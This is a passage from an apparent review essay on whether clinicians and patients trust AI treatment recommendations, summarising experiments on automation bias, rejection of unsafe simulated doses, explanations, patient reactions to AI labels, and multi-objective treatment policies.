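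Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that doctors will follow advice more readily because it reflects what other doctors do. The interviews in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* suggest why. Four clinicians found it reassuring to see how often past doctors had chosen each treatment, but three worried that it would steer novices towards common mistakes. One of them said, "I'm highly suspect of what other people do." Five clinicians, most of them experienced, judged both the program and other doctors by their own practice. A doctor may trust a guideline committee or a particular senior colleague but not the average of everybody's past prescriptions, which is roughly what behaviour cloning learns.

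Doctors' opinions of the program were also a poor predictor of how they responded to its advice. Nagendran and colleagues asked them how likely they were to use such a system, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trainees averaged 2.55 and senior doctors 2.16, both below the midpoint, yet their prescriptions shifted when they saw the program's advice. Neither their enthusiasm for AI nor their rating of the explanations predicted how closely they followed it.

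#### Radiotherapy doses

A study of cancer treatment found the same gap between opinion and behaviour. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, used a policy trained with reinforcement learning to recommend radiation doses partway through treatment, when doctors can see how the tumour and healthy tissue have responded. Nine clinicians chose doses for eight lung cancer patients, and eight clinicians chose doses for nine liver cancer patients, first alone and then with the program's advice and its predictions of tumour control and side effects.

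The clinicians changed 57% of their lung decisions and 47% of their liver decisions after seeing the advice. They followed a recommendation more closely when they said they trusted it (correlations of 0.59 for lung and 0.70 for liver). Since they rated their trust alongside the decision, some may have reported trust because they had just agreed with the advice. Two of the lung clinicians changed nothing. One of them gave every recommendation the highest trust rating, and the other pointed out that several major trials had found no benefit from raising the dose.

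Advice also made the clinicians' doses more alike. On a statistic where 0 means no consistency between clinicians and 1 means perfect consistency, consistency rose from 0.14 to 0.22 for lung decisions and from 0.16 to 0.26 for liver decisions, though the uncertainty around these figures is wide. More consistent doses would be an improvement if the recommendations were right, but nobody knows whether they were, because each patient in the records had received only one course of treatment.

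#### Being on the screen is enough

An AI system can affect treatment without recommending anything. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 doctors training in intensive care to plan treatment for four complicated sepsis patients, using several displays. The displays showed information from a trained model that finds similar past patients, and only some displays recommended a treatment. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display for this patient, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six who saw no display considered diuretics.

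With so few doctors, chance could explain part of the difference. If the effect is real, a set-valued policy may make a doctor more likely to give a treatment just by listing it, even if the policy doesn't rank the options.

### Stopping a dangerous dose

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors reject bad advice, using a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, working monitors and a nurse played by a researcher. Each of 38 physicians saw six patients with sepsis. For each one, they examined the patient, chose doses, saw the AI's recommendation and chose again. They then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

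The researchers wrote six synthetic recommendations for each physician, four safe and two unsafe, and told the physicians that the system had done well on past records but had not been tested on new patients. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so they could clearly tell the two apart. But about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would have gone ahead. The paper's summary gives a rejection rate of 92%, which also counts cases where the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion. That count is generous, because physicians had wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so some of those requests did not come from spotting a dangerous dose.

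How much these errors matter depends on how often a real system gives dangerous advice. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is dangerous, and doctors behave as they did in the simulation. Of 10,000 recommendations, 100 would be dangerous, and doctors would let 17 of them through. They would also stop about 2,900 safe ones, roughly 35 for every dangerous one they caught. With 18 decisions per patient, 10,000 recommendations cover about 550 patients, so around one patient in 33 would get a dangerous dose. Doctors might do worse in practice, because it is harder to stay alert for an error that occurs once in 100 recommendations than for one that occurs once in three, as in the simulation.

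Physicians would probably find moderate errors harder to spot. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have made their physicians seem more reliable than they would be with ordinary errors. An independent panel of intensive care specialists had checked the scenarios, so the experiment shows that physicians reject doses that other specialists consider unreasonable. But a policy that had discovered a better treatment would also sometimes recommend unusual doses, and physicians would be wrong to reject those.

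#### Rejected advice can still change the dose

A doctor who refuses to give a recommended dose may still move towards it. Festor's team measured this with a standard formula:

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

A result of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Suppose she plans to give the toy patient 0.10 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. If the program recommends 0.15 and she gives 0.11, its influence is 0.2. If it recommends 0.50 and she gives 0.18, its influence is also 0.2, but her dose has risen eight times as much.

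The team found no significant difference in how much safe and unsafe advice influenced physicians. Average vasopressor doses changed by 0.08 after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The physicians whose doses changed most after unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help, which is reassuring if a senior doctor is available. Junior physicians wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%.

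Other people in the room can also persuade a physician to accept an unsafe dose. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, first stopped the unsafe dose and then accepted it.

#### Where the physicians looked

Explanations should help most when advice is wrong, because a doctor can look for the faulty reasoning. To help check whether doctors do this, the physicians in the mock ward wore eye-tracking glasses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where the 19 physicians with usable data looked.

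Next to each recommendation, the screen displayed four explanations of kinds that real reinforcement learning systems can provide:

- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, based on action values
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five most important measurements
- the three past patients who had influenced the program most

Physicians' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. This increase of about 25% was not statistically significant, but with so few physicians, the study can't rule out that explanations get more attention when advice is unsafe. Physicians also did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient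 significantly more often after unsafe advice, possibly because an extreme dose looks wrong without further checking.

The physicians found the explanations useful, rating them 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at each explanation.

### Following advice that looks reasonable

Incorrect recommendations are harder to catch when they are for treatments that doctors often give. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested this with 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for invented patients. The researchers simulated the advice and made one recommendation in three wrong. For one patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, a common antidepressant that guidelines advise against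 in such cases.

Five specialists rated 24 drugs for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's accuracy was the average rating of the drugs they chose. Without advice, the clinicians' average accuracy was 0.357.

| Explanation given with the advice | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A statement that the advice used diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
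| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Specialists' rules for prescribing | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Doctors' accuracy fell from 0.357 without advice to 0.262 when wrong advice was explained by four features of the patient's history. This was the only kind of explanation with which the fall was significant. Accuracy was also lower than with unexplained wrong advice (0.298), but not significantly. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of explanation doesn't protect doctors from wrong advice, but not that it makes them more likely to follow such advice.

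The prescribing rules are more relevant to the value of clinical expertise because two specialists wrote them. One rule favours a sedating drug for a patient who can't sleep. When wrong advice came with these rules, accuracy was 0.327, the closest of the four to the level without advice. A doctor may find it easier to notice that a drug conflicts with a familiar rule than to dispute a list of features. The differences between the explanations are too uncertain to establish this, but it would be worth testing in a larger experiment.

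The clinicians also made poor use of good advice. Correct recommendations raised their average accuracy only to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement, although following them every time would have scored 1. Two-thirds of the recommendations were correct, so the small gains from good advice and the larger loss from bad advice cancelled out, and accuracy with advice averaged 0.356. If only one recommendation in ten had been wrong and the clinicians had responded in the same way, they would have averaged about 0.376, still far below the program's accuracy on its own.

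Clinicians' stated confidence barely changed with the advice. It was 3.67 out of 5 without advice, 3.65 with correct advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. Clinicians who said they knew most about machine learning rated the advice as more useful than others did, but chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about machine learning.

#### Automation bias

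Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for contradictory information, or despite having it. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest example. In this study, 23 health professionals decided whether to admit ten invented cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. A prediction model trained on real patients advised them on each one.

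The model's advice is based only on how severe the COVID-19 is likely to become. The researchers built two cases in which the patient needed admission for a different reason. One patient was described as having failing kidneys after chemotherapy three days earlier. The model advised sending him home, and 15 of the 23 professionals (65%) agreed. In the other case, 11 (48%) followed the wrong advice. When the model was right, the professionals made the correct decision almost nine times out of ten.

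This matters for the argument that doctors will supply what a program leaves out, as the doctor does for the clammy patients. These professionals had the information the model lacked, and many still followed the model. But nobody judged the cases without the model, so some might have sent the patients home even without its advice.

Only the second of these cases came with the model's explanation, and fewer people followed the wrong advice there. That may be because of the explanation or because the patients were different. Professionals who agreed with the model took a median of 48 seconds per case without explanations and 38 seconds with them. Those who disagreed took 61 seconds without explanations and 84 seconds with them, though this difference was not significant. Explanations may speed up agreement and make doctors who already have doubts think for longer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning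 for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* warns that a recommendation with an explanation can lead to overreliance, and argues that the kind of help should vary with the person and the decision.

Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem. The intensive care physicians in the simulation did much better, probably because the doses were extreme and the physicians specialized in the condition.

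### Does it matter that clinicians helped to build the policy?

Yazzourh and colleagues argue that a partnership with medical experts would increase confidence in a program's recommendations. An experiment to test this would have to vary whether clinicians helped build the policy, or at least whether doctors believed clinicians had. None of these studies varied either.

| Study | Source of the advice | What it measured |
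|---|---|---|
| *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* | Trained policy | Confidence, agreement |
| Nagendran and colleagues, on doses | Trained policy | Agreement, opinions of the system |
| Niraula and colleagues | Trained policy | Confidence, agreement |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Trained model of similar patients | Effect on doctors' reasoning |
| Festor and colleagues | Written by researchers | Agreement, appropriate reliance |
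| Nagendran and colleagues, on eye tracking | Written by researchers | Attention, opinions of explanations |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Written by researchers | Confidence, appropriate reliance |
| Wysocki and colleagues | Trained prediction model, with two cases designed to mislead it | Opinions of the model, appropriate reliance |

These experiments therefore don't test the central claim about trust. Two come close. Nagendran's team varied whether doctors saw colleagues' doses or a program's, and Jacobs's team varied whether specialists had written the explanation, but clinicians' expertise didn't change the policy behind the advice in either experiment. Niraula and colleagues also mention work by Barata and colleagues on skin cancer, in which experts supplied the rewards and diagnostic decisions improved. But better decisions don't measure trust, and diagnosis is a different task from multi-stage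 treatment.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that doctors are more comfortable with advice that resembles normal practice. In the liver cancer cases, clinicians' confidence rose as their chosen dose got closer to the standard one (a correlation of 0.48 when they had advice). For lung cancer the correlation was close to zero. Clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* became sceptical when the advice departed from guidelines, and one said he could be persuaded by a program that matched his own decisions 95% of the time. Doctors would therefore probably be more comfortable with a policy trained to stay close to clinicians' choices. But they would be just as comfortable with a policy that reached the same recommendations without any help from clinicians, and with recommendations that follow usual practice where it is wrong.

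Several other clinicians in that study said that their trust would depend on published evidence of better patient outcomes, and two suggested a randomised trial. The doctors in Nagendran's dosing experiment likewise rated trial evidence as slightly more important than observational evidence (3.33 against 3.01 out of 5).

Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by showing doctors the same set of right and wrong recommendations and telling a random half that intensive care specialists had helped to design the system. This would have to be true, which is easy to arrange. Suppose that telling doctors this raised their acceptance of right advice from 70% to 80% and of wrong advice from 20% to 30%. They would trust the system more but would be no better at telling good advice from bad. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, they would accept nine more right recommendations and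 one more wrong one in every 100. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the wrong one does. A second experiment could compare policies built with and without clinicians, without telling doctors which is which, to find out whether clinicians' expertise makes the advice itself easier to judge.

Clinicians can also contribute after a system is in use. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using doctors' rejections of advice to improve the program, so that its advice comes to reflect their judgement and they reject it less often. If one recommendation in 100 were dangerous and doctors rejected advice at the rates in Festor's simulation, about 35 of every 36 rejections would be of safe advice. The program would mostly learn which acceptable doses doctors prefer, and might also learn to avoid unfamiliar doses that were better.

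A fall in rejections would also be hard to interpret, because doctors reject less advice when they stop checking it. A hospital could test whether its doctors are still checking by occasionally giving them simulated patients, with errors planted in the advice, and recording how many errors they catch.

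## Are patients more confident when a clinician is involved?

Yazzourh and colleagues argue that expert input would reassure patients and make them more willing to accept the technology, but the two sources they cite did not measure patients' confidence. A patient may not know that a program suggested a dose, while a doctor who distrusts the dose can refuse to give it.

The method on Love and colleagues' poster keeps a running score of each adviser's reliability. For example, a score of 0.50 might rise to 0.55 if the program rates the adviser's next piece of advice as probably right. The advisers are simulated, and no patients took part. Holzinger and colleagues asked one pathologist to explain a diagnosis from a liver biopsy, and they specify that they mean an explanation from one doctor to another.

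Testing the claim requires patients, or people imagining themselves as patients, and a comparison in which only the doctor's involvement changes.

### The same advice under three labels

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants read four short exchanges about stopping smoking, having a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, which ChatGPT had drafted and a doctor had edited. The researchers told a third of the participants that a doctor had written the answers, a third that AI had, and a third that a doctor and AI had worked together.

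The first experiment had 1,050 participants. The differences below are in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Reliability | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor rated above AI | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Doctor rated above doctor with AI | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Doctor with AI against AI | No significant difference | No significant difference |

These effects are small. With a difference of 0.28, a random person from the doctor group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI group about 58% of the time. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

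The bottom row is the most relevant to the claim. If a doctor's involvement made people more confident in AI advice, the combined label should have scored higher than the AI label. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.27, but it could have missed a smaller benefit.

The second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population, produced the same pattern. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had helped to produce it. But when the researchers offered a link to the supposed service, 19.3% of the doctor group saved it, compared with 18.5% of the AI group and 22.9% of the combined group. Neither the AI group nor the combined group differed significantly from the doctor group, so people were still curious about the service despite the lower ratings.

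Surveys seem to contradict these results. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* (2021), patients rated their comfort with AI in treatment planning at 3.77 if a doctor supervised it and 1.57 if not. When asked whose treatment decision should prevail if the doctor and the AI disagreed, 146 of the 154 patients who chose a side chose the doctor. The review *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (2025) found that across nine studies most patients preferred doctors using AI to AI acting alone.

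The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Patients in the 2021 survey rated AI both with and without supervision, which drew their attention to the possibility that nobody was checking. Each of Reis's participants saw only one label. If a patient already assumes that a doctor has checked her dose, being told so might do little to reassure her, even though she might be alarmed to learn that no doctor had.

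### A promise from the family doctor

*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) asked 2,675 American adults to imagine that their family doctor suspected leukaemia or sleep apnoea. They chose between seeing a specialist and going to a clinic where AI would make the diagnosis, at the same cost. After weighting to match the US population, 52.9% chose the specialist and 47.1% the AI clinic.

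Robertson and colleagues also varied the family doctor's role at random. Half the participants read that the doctor would explain the results and incorporate them into a final opinion. The other half read that they would get the diagnosis and instructions through an online portal. The researchers expected the doctor's involvement to make the AI clinic more attractive, but it had no significant effect (odds ratio 0.88, where above 1 favours AI).

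This is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems, because the doctor made the same promise about both clinics. If the promise reassured people equally about the specialist and the AI, their choice between the two would not change. The experiment shows that the promise didn't make people more likely to choose the AI, but it can't show whether they felt more confident.

Three other changes did make people more likely to choose AI:

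- The doctor said studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists (odds ratio 1.48).
- A trained counsellor at the AI clinic would spend 45 minutes listening to the patient (1.27).
- The doctor had been recommending the AI clinic to all patients for some time (1.25).

An odds ratio of 1.48 would correspond to an increase in the share choosing AI from, for example, 43% to 53%. So evidence of accuracy mattered more than the promise of a doctor's help, though a doctor's recommendation also had some influence.

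### Letting the doctor judge first

Patients may care how a doctor uses AI as well as whether she does. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor, who always made the final decision. In one version, AI only highlighted features of the retinal images, and in another it also suggested a diagnosis.

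Among the 489 participants in the first experiment, trust in the decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 when AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly.

The second experiment, with 570 participants, also varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. When the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, people again trusted the decision less if AI had suggested a diagnosis. When the doctor examined the images first, this difference disappeared. Participants said they worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor. The worry is reasonable, since many of the professionals in Wysocki's experiment followed the model's wrong advice.

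This is the best evidence here that a clinician's involvement can affect patients' confidence. It suggests that the doctor could choose a dose before the program shows its own, as the physicians in Festor's simulation did. That would take more time at every step, and Schaffernak's participants read about a single decision per visit.

### Supervising a decision and training a policy

The doctors in these experiments reviewed an answer, explained a result or made a decision about one patient. A clinician who helps to train a policy might instead choose the reward or supply the records that the program imitates, and she may never meet the patients treated under it. Unlike a supervising doctor, a doctor who helped to write the reward two years earlier cannot notice that a patient looks grey and clammy and change the dose.

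Patients have different reasons to trust a program that doctors helped to design and one whose advice a doctor checks, so evidence about one kind of involvement is weak evidence about the other. Researchers could test them together by telling participants that the program has either kind of involvement, both, or neither. The combination matters because a hospital might cite doctors' role in the design to justify less checking.

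Clinicians' input could also raise patients' confidence indirectly. Robertson's result suggests that patients would trust a policy more if their doctor could cite good evidence that it worked. If clinicians' expertise made the policy better and a trial showed this, the trial might reassure patients even if they didn't know who had designed the program.

Patients may also be more confident in advice that sounds familiar. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) reports that people found advice more credible when they thought it came from a nurse rather than AI. But whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more than its source, particularly when the risks were high. A policy that stays close to usual practice would probably give fewer surprising recommendations, so patients might trust it more, but they would also be slower to accept a surprising treatment that was better.

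### From diagnosis to a course of treatment

Most of this evidence concerns diagnosis or general advice, but the distrust of AI seems to extend to treatment. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 when the description did not mention AI and 3.61 when it said the doctor used AI for treatment. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.15. The ratings did not differ significantly between doctors who used AI for treatment, diagnosis or paperwork.

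*Exploring Primary Care Patients’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, describes a study in which patients preferred doctors to AI for every task except planning treatment from current scientific evidence.

Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, studied decisions closer to those that treatment policies make. In 2024 they asked 1,185 American adults about six situations, including whether to proceed with sepsis treatment for a relative in intensive care. The recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor using a simple risk calculator, or a doctor using AI. The figures below are odds relative to the doctor using a calculator.

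| | Doctor alone | Doctor with calculator | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting the recommendation | 1.35 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Intending to follow it | 0.88 | 1 | 0.84 |

Pairing a doctor with AI cut the odds of trust by more than half (0.59/1.35 = 0.44) but hardly changed the odds that people would follow the advice (0.84/0.88 = 0.95). A hospital that looked only at whether patients accepted treatment could miss a large loss of trust. The comparison between AI and the calculator is less fair, because participants were told that calculators can easily explain their predictions and that AI cannot always do so.

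Trust also varied with the decision. People were more likely to trust a recommendation about a lung biopsy than one about sepsis, and less likely to trust one to go home from the emergency room based on a low risk of worsening heart failure. They may therefore be less likely to trust policies that recommend less treatment than usual, although the situations differed in many other ways.

None of these experiments followed a person through a series of decisions. In a chronic illness, small differences in willingness to follow recommendations could add up. If a patient has a 95% chance of following each recommendation, independently of the others, she has a 77% chance of following five in a row. At 90%, that chance falls to 59%. But she will also see how the treatment is going, and a month of good glucose readings may raise her confidence more than any label. In sepsis, 18 decisions may be made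 while the patient is unconscious, so the relevant confidence is often the family's.

### Putting patients' priorities into the policy

Patients may also have more confidence in a policy that takes their priorities into account. Antipsychotic drugs, for example, can relieve the symptoms of schizophrenia but cause serious weight gain, and patients differ in how much weight gain they will accept for that relief. *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) develops a set-valued policy that keeps every treatment that would be best under some trade-off between outcomes.

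Suppose a patient can take one of four drugs, each with a score for symptom relief and a score for avoiding weight gain. Higher scores are better.

| Drug | Symptom relief | Avoiding weight gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 75 |
| C | 58 | 50 |
| D | 56 | 48 |

The obvious method is to ask how much each outcome matters and take a weighted average, but this never selects C, whatever the weights. A has the highest average when symptoms get more than about 53% of the weight, and B does when they get less. For example, A comes first with 65 if symptoms get 70%, and B comes first with 64.5 if they get 30%. Yet C is the right choice for a patient who mainly wants to avoid a bad result on either outcome, because the lower of its two scores is 50, compared with 40 for B and 30 for A.

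Lizotte and Laber therefore remove a treatment $a$ only if some other treatment $a'$ satisfies

$$Q_d(s,a')\ge Q_d(s,a)\ \text{for every outcome } d,\quad\text{with}\ >\ \text{for at least one}$$

where $Q_d$ is the action value for outcome $d$. This removes D, which is worse than C on both outcomes, and keeps the other three. They also offer a looser rule that ignores differences too small to matter clinically. If a difference of up to 2.5 points doesn't matter, D stays on the list, which would help a patient who is allergic to C.

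With more than one decision, the results of the first drug depend on what the patient chooses later, and her priorities may change once she has lived with a side effect. Lizotte and others previously assumed that her priorities stayed fixed. The newer method works backwards from the last decision and keeps a pair of scores for each first drug under each later policy the patient might follow.

Suppose that starting with A leads to scores of 80 and 30 if she later focuses on symptoms, or 65 and 52 if she later focuses on weight. Starting with C leads to 58 and 50, or 62 and 60. A's second pair beats C's first on both outcomes, but no pair beats C's second on both. A lenient rule keeps C because at least one of its pairs is unbeaten, while a strict rule removes C because the patient could end up with 58 and 50 when starting with A could have led to 65 and 52.

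Lizotte and Laber tried this on CATIE, the schizophrenia trial, using a standard symptom scale and body mass index. Of the five drugs considered for the first treatment, the weighted-average method offered an average of 2.26 per patient state. For many states it offered only olanzapine, which did better on symptoms, and ziprasidone, which did better on weight. The new method offered an average of 4.14 drugs with the lenient rule, and 2.56 with the strict rule and a 2.5-point allowance for unimportant differences.

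The lenient rule kept an average of 4.14 of the five drugs, so it ruled out less than one. That may accurately reflect the trade-offs, but it leaves nearly the whole decision to the patient and her doctor. The method also ignores uncertainty in the estimated scores, though Lizotte and Laber planned to account for it. They did not ask patients about their priorities or test whether a list like this would make anyone more confident.

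Yazzourh and colleagues suggest re-examining the method with experts' preferences instead of patients'. That would suit a choice that depends on technical knowledge, but it would remove the main reason for a patient to trust the list. A doctor can say how much weight people usually gain on olanzapine and which differences are too small to matter, but the patient has to tell the doctor how much the weight gain would bother her, and her answer may change after six months on the drug.
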